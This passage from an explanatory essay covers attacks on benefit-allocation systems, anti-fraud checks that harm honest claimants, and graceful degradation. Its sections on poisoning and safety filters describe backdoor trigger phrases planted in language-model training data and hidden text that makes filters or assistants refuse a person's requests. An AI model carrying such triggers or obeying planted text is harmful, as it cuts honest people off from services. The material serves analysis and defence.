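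Checking the labels would not expose the attack, because staff labelled all 50 claims correctly. Checking overall accuracy would not reveal much either, even if the model flagged every honest hostel resident, because they make up only 2% of honest claimants. The attack works because the group is small. If 5,000 of the past claims had come from hostels, the same 50 fake claims would have raised the group's apparent fraud rate only from 2% to 3%.

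The effect is rarely this clear in real models, which combine many features, but the early experiments found the same pattern. In 2021 Matthew Jagielski and colleagues showed in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* that the method worked on several types of data and model, and proved that, under some assumptions, no defence can prevent it. In 2020 David Solans, Battista Biggio and Carlos Castillo attacked fairness directly by planting records that widened the gap in errors between demographic groups. In the same year, Hongyan Chang and colleagues found that training a model to be fair can make it easier to poison. A method that gives a small group as much influence as a large one also gives each false record in the small group more influence.

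Language models have a related weakness. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 documents planted in a model's training data could make it produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. The number needed was about the same for all the model sizes they tested. In principle, an adversary could choose a phrase used mostly by one group, such as the name of a neighbourhood, to cut that group off from a service. The researchers didn't test this, and their largest model was small by current standards.

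Nobody seems to have publicly documented anyone poisoning a working allocation system against a chosen group. People do poison deployed models for gain, though. Elie Bursztein of Google wrote in 2018 that spammers had made at least four large attempts within a few months to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting spam as legitimate mail. Google noticed those attempts, but an attack on 2% of claimants would be much harder to spot, so the lack of known cases is only weakly reassuring.

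The same distortion can arise without anyone intending it. Ghost-student rings prefer the identities of people who never went to college, so a model trained on the fake applications colleges caught could flag real people who first apply in their thirties.

### Making a safety filter refuse

Many AI services use a filter to block dangerous requests. Attackers usually try to get past it, but they can also make it block harmless requests. In 2024, Qingzhao Zhang, Ziyang Xiong and Z. Morley Mao showed that an attacker who slipped a short, innocent-looking piece of text into a person's prompts could make a leading filter reject nearly all of that person's requests. In the same year, Avital Shafran, Roei Schuster and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that a single planted document could stop an AI assistant from answering a chosen question. The assistant retrieved the document while looking for an answer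 and then declined to give one. Operators have since replaced the models in these experiments, so the results are better evidence that such attacks are possible than that they would work today.

An allocation system is vulnerable to this attack if it reads documents that someone other than the applicant wrote. A landlord with a grudge could hide such text in a tenant's reference, and the housing office's AI might then refuse to process the tenant's file. The caseworker would see only that a safety filter had blocked the file, and could easily conclude that the tenant had sent something dangerous. There is no well-documented case of anyone doing this to a public service. Sending blocked files to staff would limit the damage, unless the attacker had blocked more files than the staff could handle.

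### Who loses most

A four-week delay annoys a claimant with two months' savings, but one who lives from payment to payment may miss the rent. Claimants also cannot switch to another provider, as shoppers can when a website stops working, because only one office pays the benefit.

People also differ in how well they can fight a wrong decision. Monitori had reporters who could track down the man behind the claims and an international network to publicise the case. Most people who lose an account lack such resources. In *The weaponization of platform governance*, Meisner (2023) interviewed creators who had been mass-reported and found that they had few places to turn for support. The attack can also restrict their access to the platform's own help. The official appeal was itself dangerous for the anonymous Tanzanian activist.

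The operator's response can add to the harm. Schmitz and colleagues note that fees and compulsory in-person appointments are among the quickest ways to stop a flood, but that they mostly deter people who are poorer or less comfortable with computers. These obstacles may not deter an organised adversary at all. Australia's government, for example, has considered bringing back fees for requesting official documents, but a well-funded campaign could pay them.

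Operators may not notice much of this harm, because people who can't manage an appeal don't appear in the appeal statistics. If half of wrongly refused claimants appeal when they have an adviser, but only one in twenty do when they don't, the error rate estimated from appeals will be a tenth as high for claimants without advisers, even if the true rates are equal. To find out whom an attack has hurt, an operator therefore has to contact a random sample of the people it turned away or kept waiting.

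## Anti-fraud checks that harm honest applicants

Operators' own checks can also delay or refuse honest people, even when nobody is attacking the system. The rarer fraud is, the more likely it is that a flagged claim is honest. In an ordinary week at the hypothetical benefits office, 200 of the 10,000 claims are fraudulent, and about 27% of the claims the model flags are fraudulent. If only 10 claims were fraudulent, the same model, with the same error rates, would flag 9 of them and 5% of the 9,990 honest claims, or about 500. Under 2% of the flagged claims would then be fraudulent.

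| Fraudulent claims per 10,000 | Fraudulent claims flagged | Honest claims flagged | Share of flagged claims that are fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| 50 | 45 | 498 | 8% |
| 10 | 9 | 500 | 1.8% |

In general, if a share *p* of claims is fraudulent, and the model flags a share *d* of the fraudulent claims and a share *f* of the honest ones, the fraudulent share of flagged claims is

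*pd*/(*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

For half of the flagged claims in the last row to be fraudulent, *f* would have to fall from 5% to 0.09%, or one honest claimant in 1,110. Few fraud models are likely to achieve a rate that low.

Staff review helps less than people might hope. If reviewers wrongly refuse 2% of the honest claims they look at, they turn away 10 honest people a week while stopping 9 frauds. Reviewers may also stop looking carefully when they see about 55 honest claims for every fraudulent one.

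### A three-day hold on telephone claims

In March 2025 the US Social Security Administration announced that people could no longer claim benefits by telephone. It backed down after protests, and from 14 April it accepted telephone claims but ran a software check on them. In PLANADVISER's *Amid Some Confusion, Social Security Begins Use of New Anti-Fraud Measures*, the agency describes the check as a search for "patterns and anomalies within a person's account". Staff had to hold claims for up to three business days while the check ran, and people whose claims looked suspicious had to prove their identity at an office.

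The policy followed public claims that confused two percentages. An engineer at DOGE, Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, told Fox News that 40% of calls to change bank details came from fraudsters. Ivanova (2025) explains in *DOGE said 40% of the Social Security Administration’s calls were ‘fraudulent,’* that the agency had reported that about 40% of direct-deposit *fraud* involved such a call. Suppose 100,000 people phone to change their bank details, and fraudsters redirect 100 people's payments, 40 of them by phone. Then 40% of the frauds involve a call, but only 0.04% of the calls are fraudulent.

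On 9 May Stephen Evangelista, the deputy commissioner for operations, asked the commissioner to end the hold. In a memo that the Social Security Administration (2025) released in December after a freedom-of-information request, he wrote that the hold had caused a 25% drop in field offices' ability to process retirement claims on time. He said it had produced "no appreciable results in terms of actual fraud" and that none of the flagged cases had a high probability of being fraudulent.

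Nextgov/FCW's *DOGE went looking for phone fraud at SSA — and found almost none* (2025) gave a slightly different count, reporting that two claims out of more than 110,000 had a high probability of fraud and that the check had flagged fewer than 1% of claims. The article also quotes phrases that do not appear in the released memo, so its reporter probably saw another document or draft. The difference hardly affects the case against the hold. Two in 110,000 is one in 55,000, and nobody had confirmed that either claim was fraudulent. If the agency had held every claim for the full three days, it would have imposed about 165,000 business days of waiting for each high-probability claim it found.

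The hold was one of several reasons people waited. According to AARP's *Social Security Drops 3-Day Hold on Benefit Claims by Phone*, pending claims for retirement benefits, survivor benefits and Medicare rose from 364,277 in September 2024 to 597,022 in April 2025, but the hold was in place for only the last two weeks or so of that period. The agency blamed a record number of people reaching retirement age and a new law that extended eligibility. A union president said the hold contributed but thought the staff shortage mattered more, since more than 3,000 workers had taken buyouts or early retirement.

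The agency dropped the hold from 17 May. It kept screening telephone claims but narrowed the criteria, which were meant to flag only the claims most likely to be fraudulent. Under Evangelista's proposal, if the software flagged a claim after staff had decided it, the case would go to a specialist payment-integrity unit in Boston. Honest claimants would no longer have to wait for a check that almost all of them would pass.

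The agency defended its other new checks, which covered requests to change bank details. It told reporters that these had flagged more than 20,000 Social Security numbers and avoided an estimated $19.9 million in losses between 29 March and 26 April. In Nextgov/FCW's *SSA changes phone fraud policies after finding very little fraud*, a spokesperson said that up to 72% of the people flagged had not resubmitted their requests, and called this a strong sign that many of the attempts were not legitimate.

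It could also mean that honest people gave up. An 80-year-old who fails a security question and lives two hours from an office may decide to keep the old bank account. At least 5,600 of the people (28%) did try again, and many of them were presumably honest.

Ivanova reports that Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, had proposed the opposite test, saying the easiest way to find fraudsters was to stop payments and see who complained. If officials treat both silence and complaint as signs of guilt, honest people will look guilty whether or not they complain.

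### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The telephone hold delayed most people by a few days. In the Netherlands, a crackdown on childcare benefit fraud drove families into debt, and some lost their homes.

The scheme, which began in 2005, reimburses working parents for part of the cost of day care. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that the tax authorities paid the benefit in advance and calculated the correct amount afterwards, so parents sometimes had to repay the excess. Paying in advance helps people who can't afford to wait, but it makes errors almost inevitable, because a parent's income and hours may change during the year. It also gives a fraudster time to collect the money and leave.

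From 2011 the government adopted increasingly harsh and automated enforcement because it feared that people would game the system. In 2013 the tax authorities added a "risk classification model", which scored applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate. The model was partly self-learning, meaning it adjusted its own rules as it received new data. One of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and non-citizens got higher risk scores.

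When the model selected a family, the authorities immediately suspended the family's payments. A civil servant then investigated, but could not see why the model had given a high score. Officials asked parents for more evidence but refused to tell them what was missing or wrong, so a parent who had lost one document had to guess which one.

The authorities could reclaim a family's entire benefit over a mistake as small as a missing signature on a childcare contract, or a late or incomplete payment of the parent's own share of the fees. Poorer families lost most because the scheme had paid them most, up to 96% of their costs compared with a third for rich families. If two families each had childcare bills of €20,000 and paid €50 too little of their own share, the richer one would have to return about €6,700 and the poorer one €19,200, which is 384 times the size of its mistake.

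If officials had labelled a parent a fraudster and the debt was more than €3,000, they also recorded deliberate intent or gross negligence, without checking for either. Parents with this second label could not repay in instalments. Both families in the example would have exceeded the threshold, because it depended only on the size of the debt.

A case summary by the University of Antwerp puts the average sum reclaimed at €27,500 to €30,000. DutchNews.nl's *Wide-ranging inquiry into discredited anti-fraud strategy begins* (2023) describes Dulce Goncalves-Tavares, whom the tax office ordered to repay €200,000. Before admitting its mistake, the office took part of her earnings, leaving her as little as €250 a month to support her family. A couple came under suspicion after they added half an hour of childcare to one claim and deducted it from a later week. Their children went into care, and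 the couple told the inquiry that the government had had the children for nine years.

About 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward as victims by mid-2021. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January of that year.

### Did the "Bulgarian fraud" cause the crackdown?

Accounts of the scandal often start with a fraud that became a political issue in 2013. Bulgarian gangs had brought busloads of people to the Netherlands to register as residents, claim benefits and go home. The University of Antwerp's summary treats this fraud as the origin of the crackdown. It estimates the losses from the fraud at €10 million, compared with a €500 million fund to compensate the parents.

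The dates don't support such a large role. Amnesty International traces the tightening of Dutch social security enforcement to the 1980s and 1990s, and the harsher measures against childcare benefit fraud to 2011. In 2003, Mark Rutte, then a junior minister and later prime minister, had already demanded extra checks on welfare claimants of Somali origin. In addition, the gangs claimed healthcare and housing benefits, not childcare benefits.

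The affair probably made matters worse. DutchNews.nl reports that many people saw the furore as one reason the tax office became more aggressive towards claimants without Dutch nationality. The authorities adopted the risk model in the same year, but they were already automating enforcement and might well have done so anyway. In *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law", 2024), a Dutch House of Representatives committee that examined 30 years of fraud policy places the blame more broadly, on ministers, parliament, officials and courts, and dates some of the legal errors back almost two decades.

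### What the model did and what people did

It is tempting to call this a disaster caused by AI. Amnesty International, whose report is about the model, is more careful and calls it a small but important part of the scandal. The main harms had different causes:

| Harm | Main cause |
|---|---|
| Parents without Dutch citizenship came under more suspicion | The model's use of nationality, and officials who singled out nationalities themselves |
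| Payments stopped before anyone had found an error | The tax authorities' policy |
| Parents could not learn what was wrong | Officials' refusal to explain, made worse by a model that gave no reasons |
| A small error cost the whole benefit | The law, as officials and judges read it |
| Families could not repay in instalments | The €3,000 rule |

If the model had been perfect and had flagged only applications with real errors, families would still have had to repay everything over a missing signature, and the authorities would have found more such families. A more accurate model could therefore have made the scandal worse. Even a poor model would have done little damage if its flags had led only to a phone call asking for the signature.

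For years the highest administrative court accepted the authorities' view that the law required them to reclaim the full amount. In October 2019 it reversed its position and held that the law allowed them to take the circumstances into account.

The model and the officials also influenced each other. The University of Antwerp describes a case in which about 100 parents of Ghanaian origin came under suspicion at one childcare institution, and officials decided to investigate all 6,047 parents of Ghanaian origin in the country. Decisions like this can bias a model trained on past investigations. For example, two groups of 10,000 parents might each make errors in 10% of applications. If officials check 6,000 parents in one group and 1,000 in the other, they find 600 errors in the first and 100 in the second. A model that counts every unchecked application as correct would estimate the error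 rate at 6% for the first group and 1% for the second.

Officials also had a financial reason to find fraud, because the authorities had to show that their detection methods recovered enough money to cover the costs. An official who accepted a parent's explanation recovered nothing, whereas a false accusation improved the accounts as much as an accurate one, provided the parent paid.

### Rotterdam's welfare model

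The city of Rotterdam used a model to choose which welfare recipients to investigate. According to an article carried by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, it gave a risk score to each of about 30,000 people. *rotterdam risk scores*, an online project about the model, explains that the model used gradient-boosted decision trees. These add up the results of many small flow charts, each fitted to correct the errors of the ones before it. A person's score can therefore depend on many features in combination, and neither the person nor a caseworker can easily trace the reason for it.

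People with the highest scores faced investigation. Lighthouse Reports, a journalism organisation, found that investigators sometimes asked for bank statements or proof of address. In other cases, they reportedly visited people's homes, went through their laundry and counted their toothbrushes, presumably to see whether somebody else lived there. Small errors led to benefit cuts, large repayment demands or the loss of all benefits.

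The city paused the model in 2021 after external auditors found that some of its data risked producing biased results and that people could not tell whether the model had flagged them. Someone visited by investigators because of their score therefore had no way to challenge it.

Rotterdam later gave Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED the model and its training data, which operators rarely do. The journalists rebuilt the system and tested how its scores changed with people's characteristics. They concluded that it was inaccurate and discriminated by gender and ethnicity. One input was skill in Dutch, which can act as a proxy for ethnicity even when a model has no ethnicity field. For the same reason, deleting nationality from the Dutch childcare model might have had less effect than expected.

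These tests measure only how the model scored people. To find out how many honest residents lost benefits because of it, researchers would have to follow the people it flagged through their investigations and compare them with people the city picked at random.

### Frozen unemployment accounts

When fraud is rare, false alarms are likely, but anti-fraud checks can also harm honest people when fraud is common. During the pandemic, fraudsters took more than $100 billion from US unemployment programmes, and states tried to stop them by cutting off suspicious claims.

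At the end of 2020, California stopped payments on about 1.1 million claims that a contractor's software had flagged. California's Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the state legislature, reported in 2022 that about 600,000 of these claims, or 55%, were legitimate. Up to 45% may therefore have been fraudulent, compared with at most 27% of the benefits office's flagged claims. Even so, about 600,000 unemployed people lost their income until they could prove their identity.

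The true number of honest people was probably higher. The state counted a claim as legitimate only after verifying the claimant, and some honest people surely never got that far. They may have moved and missed the letter, lacked the right documents, or found a job and stopped trying. Counting the remaining 500,000 claims as fraud repeats the mistake of the Social Security spokesperson who took people's silence as evidence against them.

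California paid unemployment benefits through Bank of America debit cards, and in October 2020 the state said the bank had frozen about 350,000 of them. Many cardholders had reported that thieves were emptying their accounts. Federal regulators found that the bank had stopped investigating these reports properly and instead ran them through an automated filter, which could reject a complaint and freeze the account of the person who made it. Some people who had already lost money to thieves therefore lost access to their accounts as well. The regulators fined the bank $225 million in July 2022.

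### What fraud costs the people who need the money

Fraud also harms needy people, which is a reason for operators to keep checking despite these cases. A thief who redirects a pensioner's direct deposit takes a month's income from somebody who may have no other. The SSA Office of the Inspector General reported in its *News Posts* in September 2025 that beneficiaries had not authorised some of the changes made to their bank details by telephone, and that payments had gone astray as a result. A check on those changes therefore addresses a real problem, even if the agency's estimate of its savings is too high.

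Fraud also weakens support for the people who depend on a programme. The Bulgarian gangs took perhaps €10 million, a small sum for a national government, but the anger they caused helped make life harder for claimants who had nothing to do with them. Stopping the gangs early and quietly might have spared honest families some of the suspicion that followed. Despite its criticism, the Dutch parliamentary committee recommended that the government combat genuine fraud while guarding against excesses.

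Operators can also argue that a check which finds little or no fraud may be deterring it. If fraudsters know that an agency screens telephone claims, they may stop claiming by phone, and the agency will then find few frauds among those claims. The argument is sound in principle, but an operator could use it to defend any check, so operators need evidence that fraud was common before the check or rises where the check is absent.

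Social Security had little such evidence for its hold. AARP cites federal reports that under 1% of Social Security payments are improper, and that fraud accounts for about 3% of those improper payments. Known fraud is therefore less than $3 in every $10,000 paid. Undetected fraud would have to be many times larger than that to justify holding every telephone claim for retirement benefits.

### What turned a check into a disaster

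The telephone hold did far less harm to each person than California's freeze, even though, by the published figures, the hold found almost no fraud and the freeze found a great deal. Inaccuracy alone therefore does not explain the worst outcomes. The difference lies mostly in what happened to people between the flag and the review. The hold delayed retirement claims by a few days, while the freeze left unemployed Californians without benefits until they could prove to an overloaded office that they had not committed fraud.

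The Dutch authorities went further and demanded that families repay years of benefits. This made the harm permanent, because the families had already spent the money on day care and could not return it. Most could probably have survived a suspension of a few weeks if they had got their money back at the end. The repayment rule probably did more damage than anything else that went wrong in the Netherlands, since it was catastrophic even for families who had been flagged correctly.

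Secrecy then kept the errors hidden. When an agency names the missing document, an honest parent can often send it the same day, and the agency learns that its flag was wrong. The Dutch parents could not do this because officials would not tell them what was missing, and people in Rotterdam didn't even know that a model had flagged them. Their failure to clear themselves could then seem to confirm that the check had been right.

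The agencies also differed in how soon they noticed the harm and whether anyone had a reason to act on it. Twenty-five days after the telephone hold began, Evangelista recommended ending it, because the operations staff were counting both the delays and the frauds, and the delays made their targets harder to meet. In the Netherlands, four government advisory bodies warned in 2016 and 2017 that the benefits system could quickly push people into serious financial trouble, and in 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the harsh treatment of 232 families. The tax authorities still treated the money they recovered as proof that their methods worked.

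## What graceful degradation means and which failure is safer

In *D825*, Anderson, Hoffman and colleagues (1962) at Burroughs, an American computer maker, describe a computer for military command centres, which needed it to keep working in a crisis. They built it from interchangeable processors, memory units and input controls. When one of these modules failed, normal operation continued, "perhaps at a reduced rate". Every part whose failure would stop the machine's primary functions had a substitute.

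A system that degrades gracefully loses quality in a planned order, so someone has to decide beforehand what it will give up first and what it must keep. At a benefits office, letting answers slow down hurts honest claimants, while loosening checks costs taxpayers money.

### Planning what to give up

Engineers usually measured a computer's performance on the assumption that nothing was broken, and separately measured its dependability by whether it was up or down. Meyer (1992), in *Performability*, recalls that neither measure suited the aircraft-control computers that two laboratories were developing for NASA in the 1970s. If faults reduced their computing power, these computers would drop tasks, starting with the least critical, so one that had dropped half its tasks but still flew the plane was neither fully up nor down.

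Meyer's solution was a combined measure called performability. The engineer picks a quantity *Y* that describes what the system accomplishes over a period, such as the share of phone calls that an exchange connects. For any set of outcomes *B*, performability is then

Perf(*B*) = P(*Y* is in *B*).

Suppose one benefits office answers 99% of claims on time every week, and another answers all of them on time in 99 weeks out of 100 and none in the remaining week. Both average 99%, but the first office answers at least 95% of claims on time every week. The second fails to do so in one week out of 100, leaving all of that week's claimants with nothing when they need it. Meyer also cites research showing that queues that build up during a breakdown can do harm long after the repair, as in the one-week flood that took 89 weeks to clear.

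Designers still have to decide what a system should give up first, since a measure of lost quality doesn't determine that. Herlihy and Wing (1991), in *Specifying graceful degradation*, offer a way to write that decision down. The designer lists the constraints that a program should satisfy. The program meets its preferred specification when it satisfies them all, and falls back on a weaker set when circumstances make that impossible. The weaker set permits behaviour that is "undesired but tolerated". Their examples cover crashes and security breaches, such as somebody acquiring a permission they shouldn't have.

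The benefits office might list these constraints:

- *Speed.* Every claimant gets an answer within a week.
- *Checking.* The office pays no flagged claim until staff have reviewed it.
- *Human refusal.* Only a member of staff can refuse a claim.

In an ordinary week the office can satisfy all three constraints. In the week of the flood it can't, but it can keep any two by giving up the third. If it gives up speed, honest people wait. If it gives up checking, it pays thousands of fake claims. If it no longer requires a human to refuse claims, the model could reject every flagged claim immediately, including honest ones. In Herlihy and Wing's relaxation lattice, some sets of constraints are neither stronger nor weaker than others. The lattice can represent these options, but the office has to rank them.

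The plan also needs to cover recovery. *Integrating Graceful Degradation and Recovery through Requirement-driven Adaptation* (Chu, Koe and colleagues, 2024) treats degradation as temporarily weakening a requirement and recovery as strengthening it again. An office that suspends a check should therefore also decide when to resume it.

### Related terms

People often use several other terms as if they meant the same thing.

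| Term | Meaning | Example at the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Disturbances barely affect the results | The model scores a badly scanned form correctly |
| Fault tolerance | Spare capacity hides a fault from users | A second server takes over when one crashes |
| Fail-fast design | A part stops and reports as soon as it detects an error | The model stops scoring when half the forms arrive with blank fields |
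| Brittleness | A small fault or overload causes a collapse | One missing database makes the office refuse everyone |
| Graceful degradation | Quality falls gradually and in a planned order | Staff postpone routine address changes so that they can keep deciding claims |

Fault tolerance depends on an assumption about how many things can go wrong at once. Zhou, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2007), in *Graceful Degradation Via Versions*, point out that this assumption sometimes fails in practice and that the whole system can then become unavailable. They recommend graceful degradation as a complement to fault tolerance for those cases. When a fail-fast design stops the model, service gets only a little worse if staff have a simpler rule ready, but stops altogether if they have nothing ready.

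Parhami (1988), in *From Defects to Failures*, distinguishes a degraded system from a failed one, using the example of car brakes that leak fluid. The brakes are degraded when the driver has to press harder, and they fail when the car doesn't stop in time. In a benefits office, the difference also depends on the claimant, because a delay that one person can manage may leave another unable to pay the rent.

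### Random faults and chosen attacks

An operator can plot service quality against the strength of an attack to see whether quality declines gradually or suddenly. In *On Distributed Communications*, Baran (1964) drew such curves for communications networks under nuclear attack. He measured the share of all stations that survived and could still reach the largest group of survivors. If an attack destroys half the stations, this share cannot exceed 50%. In simulations with 324 stations, networks with about three times the minimum number of links stayed close to this upper limit even under heavy attack. But the curves had "sharp break-points", beyond which the network deteriorated quickly. A system can therefore withstand a heavy attack and still collapse suddenly under a stronger one, so operators need to know where their own system's break-point is.

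Random faults are a poor guide to where an adversary will find a weakness. In one of Baran's examples, an enemy has to destroy 32 links to cut a network in two. If each link were independently down half the time, the chance of all 32 being down at once would be about one in four billion. But an enemy who aims nine weapons at each link cuts the network more than 90% of the time, even if each weapon has only a 50% chance of destroying its link.

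Baran thought such a raid was risky for the attacker because it could fail if the attacker misjudged the links or the weapons, so he tested the networks mainly against attacks spread evenly over all stations. That reasoning is less reassuring for a benefits office, because an adversary loses little when a batch of fake claims fails and can learn from the failure to improve the next one.

The table shows the share of the office's ordinary flagged claimants who get an answer within a week when an adversary adds fake claims. As before, the model flags 90% of the fakes and staff can do 700 reviews.

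| Fake claims added | Staff review in random order | Staff review in order of arrival, and the fakes arrive first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 300 | 74% | 64% |
| 1,000 | 45% | 0% |
| 3,000 | 21% | 0% |

Service declines gradually if staff choose which claims to review at random, but if they work in order of arrival, an adversary who submits about 780 fakes early on Monday can use up every review before an honest claimant reaches the front. The adversary could also wait for the week after Christmas, when half the staff are away. A test that spread the same number of fakes over random days would miss both problems.

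### Fail open and fail closed

Engineers say a fire door fails open if it unlocks when the power goes off, and a bank vault fails closed if it stays locked. When an allocation system can't decide reliably, it fails open if it grants requests by default and fails closed if it refuses them.

A door lock should clearly unlock when it fails, because trapping people in a fire is much worse than letting in a thief. The right default for benefits isn't obvious, because a wrong payment and a wrong refusal both do harm. Early in the pandemic, American unemployment offices paid claims almost without checking them. Within a year they had switched to the opposite default, and California stopped payment on more than a million claims, most of them legitimate.

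Where supply is fixed, an operator can't choose between these defaults. A donated liver must go to some patient or be wasted, so a transplant service that distrusts its scores can only change how it picks the patient.

Adversaries can also exploit any default. If they know that an overloaded office pays everyone, they can overload it and then submit their claims. If it refuses everyone, people who just want to do harm can do so by overloading it. Platforms that remove a reported post until somebody has reviewed it fail closed, which makes mass reporting effective. Leaving every reported post up protects the victims of false complaints but also keeps real threats and scams online.

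### When to hold a claim

An office can hold a claim instead of paying or refusing it immediately, delaying the decision or payment while staff check it. Whether a hold is worthwhile depends on the chance of fraud and the harm each kind of mistake does.

Let *q* be the probability that a claim is fraudulent. Let *L* be the loss from paying a fraudulent claim, minus whatever the office later recovers, and let *D* be the harm that the delay does to an honest claimant. Paying at once has an expected cost of *qL*. Holding the claim has an expected cost of (1 − *q*)*D*. The office should therefore hold it only if *qL* is greater than (1 − *q*)*D*, which rearranges to

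*q* > *D*/(*L* + *D*).

If *L* is £1,000 and *D* is £100, the limit is 100/1,100, or 9.1%. The table applies this limit to the three fraud rates from the earlier discussion of false alarms.

| Fraudulent claims per 10,000 | Chance that a flagged claim is fraudulent | Expected cost of paying at once | Expected cost of holding | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 27% | £269 | £73 | Hold |
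| 50 | 8.3% | £83 | £92 | Pay, check later |
| 10 | 1.8% | £18 | £98 | Pay, check later |

Holding whatever the model flags can be the right policy one year and the wrong one the next, even though the model is equally accurate in every row.

The harm from delay, *D*, also depends on the queue. Suppose each week of waiting does £100 of harm. A claimant flagged just after the flood waits about 3.8 weeks, so *D* is £381 and the limit rises to 27.6%. Ordinary flagged claims have a 26.9% chance of being fraudulent, which is now below the limit. The office should therefore pay them and check later, although it was right to hold the same kind of claim before the flood. If staff can tell which flagged claims are the most suspicious, they should release the others first.

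The formula assumes that the review is accurate and that *q* stays the same whatever the office does. Adversaries who learn that the office pays flagged claims when fraud is rare will submit more fraudulent ones. The office should therefore keep reviewing some claims at random before payment and recalculate *q* from the results.

The definition of *L* can also mislead. An office that recovers more money has a smaller *L*, which makes paying first look cheap, but recovery can itself do harm. The Dutch tax authorities paid childcare benefit in advance and did most of their damage by reclaiming it. Any harm that recovery does to honest families should be counted with the fraud losses.

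### Who bears the delay

*D* is the hardest number to defend. A figure of £100 might be the average of a £20 nuisance for nine claimants in ten and £820 of harm for the tenth, who falls behind on rent. If the limit is calculated separately for each group, it is 2% for the nine and 45% for the tenth. If each claim has a 27% chance of being fraudulent, the office should hold the nine and pay the tenth, but using the average would lead it to hold all ten. The office could ask claimants whether a delay would cause hardship, but fraudsters would say yes. Rent arrears that a landlord reported before the claim are harder to fake.

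Some harms, such as children going into care, have no sensible price because no sum makes up for them. The operator also has a reason to underestimate *D*, since other people suffer *D* while the operator itself loses *L*.

We can at least use the formula to catch a bad guess, because anyone who holds a claim implicitly assumes that *D* is less than *qL*/(1 − *q*). Social Security's hold on telephone claims found a high probability of fraud in about one claim in 55,000. Even if each of those frauds would have cost $20,000, and leaving deterrence aside, the hold made sense only if the delay did an honest claimant less than about 36 cents of harm.

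Meyer first planned to combine performance with the worth of each outcome, but decided in 1976 to keep them separate. The separation seems right for allocation systems too. Engineers can estimate how many people will wait and for how long, and officials who answer to the public can then decide how much waiting is acceptable.

The office can decide without assigning a value to *D* by setting a floor, for example that at least 90% of every group must get an answer within a week. It then judges itself by its worst-served group, because a disaster in a group as small as the hostel residents may barely change the average.

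Setting a floor for the worst-off group answers the usual objection to helping that group however many resources it takes, which is that operators could use a lot of resources on a tiny improvement for a few people. With a floor, the duty ends once the group reaches it. Figures for small groups are noisy, so the group that looks worst out of 50 may just have had a bad week. Operators should therefore choose the groups in advance and combine several weeks of data.

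The method of comparing groups matters most when supply is short. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares two ways of sharing a scarce good. Under strict ranking, an agency serves everyone in the highest category before the next, and if supply runs out partway through a category, everyone in that category has the same chance of being served. Under weighted sharing, each category gets a set portion of the supply.

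Suppose 1,000 people want housing. Group A has 400 members in the priority category and 100 outside it, while group B has 50 in it and 450 outside. The agency normally has 900 places, but fraudsters take some of them. The table shows each group's chance of a place under strict ranking and under a weighted rule that gives half the places to each category.

| Places left | Strict ranking: A and B | A's chance relative to B's | Equal portions: A and B | A's chance relative to B's |
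|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 96% and 84% | 1.15 times | 96% and 84% | 1.15 times |
| 450 | 80% and 10% | 8 times | 48% and 42% | 1.15 times |
| 90 | 16% and 2% | 8 times | 9.6% and 8.4% | 1.15 times |

Under strict ranking, the gap between the groups is 13 percentage points with 900 places and 14 with only 90. An official who tracked that gap would barely distinguish a normal year from a catastrophe, even though members of A go from slightly better odds than the other group to eight times its odds. Moon and Guha show that this ratio has no general upper limit, since a group may have almost nobody in the top category. In the example, it stays at eight once the priority category takes every place.

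Moon and Guha also apply the two rules to shelter figures from a large North American city in October 2024. If families have priority over single adults and only 5% of the shelter population gets housing, 5.5% of refugees are housed, compared with 4.4% of other people. The difference is about one percentage point, but it makes refugees 26% more likely to be housed. Giving 70% of places to families and 30% to single adults reduces this advantage to 13%. They chose those weights arbitrarily, and they model shortages in general, without any adversary.

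Under weighted sharing, 45 of the 90 places left in the example go to people outside the priority category, so 405 people inside it go without, compared with 360 under strict ranking. If the ranking identifies need well, some of them may die waiting. The case for weighted sharing is much stronger when officials suspect gaming, because it limits an adversary who fakes a way into the priority category to that category's share of the places.

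### What the law requires

Courts have made some of these choices for operators. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it stops their payments. The court reasoned that an eligible person could otherwise lose "the very means by which to live" during the dispute. It accepted that the state would pay some ineligible people and probably never recover the money.

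The hold-or-pay rule supports this. If a state suspends £400 of monthly aid until a hearing a month later, *L* is at most £400. A family that loses its home in that month can't undo the loss with £400 of back pay, so *D* is probably larger than *L*, and the limit is above 50%. The state should then keep paying unless fraud is more likely than not. But the ruling covers only people who already receive aid. New applicants generally get nothing until the office decides, so the system fails closed for them.

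Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the court allowed the government to stop disability benefits before a full hearing. It weighed the claimant's interest, the risk of a mistake and how much that risk would fall with more procedure, and the government's interest. These correspond roughly to *D*, 1 − *q* and *L*. The majority used an average *D*, reasoning that disability benefits don't depend on financial need, so a typical recipient would suffer less. George Eldridge's *D* was far above that average. The dissent pointed out that he had lost the family home to foreclosure after the payments stopped, and that the whole family had to sleep in one bed.

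The EU's Digital Services Act requires most online platforms to offer a free appeal when they remove a post, and forbids them to decide the appeal by automated means alone. They must also suspend handling complaints from people who frequently submit clearly unfounded ones. This makes mass reporting harder, though a group whose members each complain only once or twice could avoid suspension.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. It also requires protection against data poisoning and inputs designed to fool the model. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits, and those that score people's credit.

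These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that a new regulation moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the category that includes benefits and credit, without changing the obligations. People judged by those systems will therefore go without the protection for another 16 months. Other high-risk systems have until August 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act too demanding and complains that the reform was mostly cosmetic and only gave Brussels more time.

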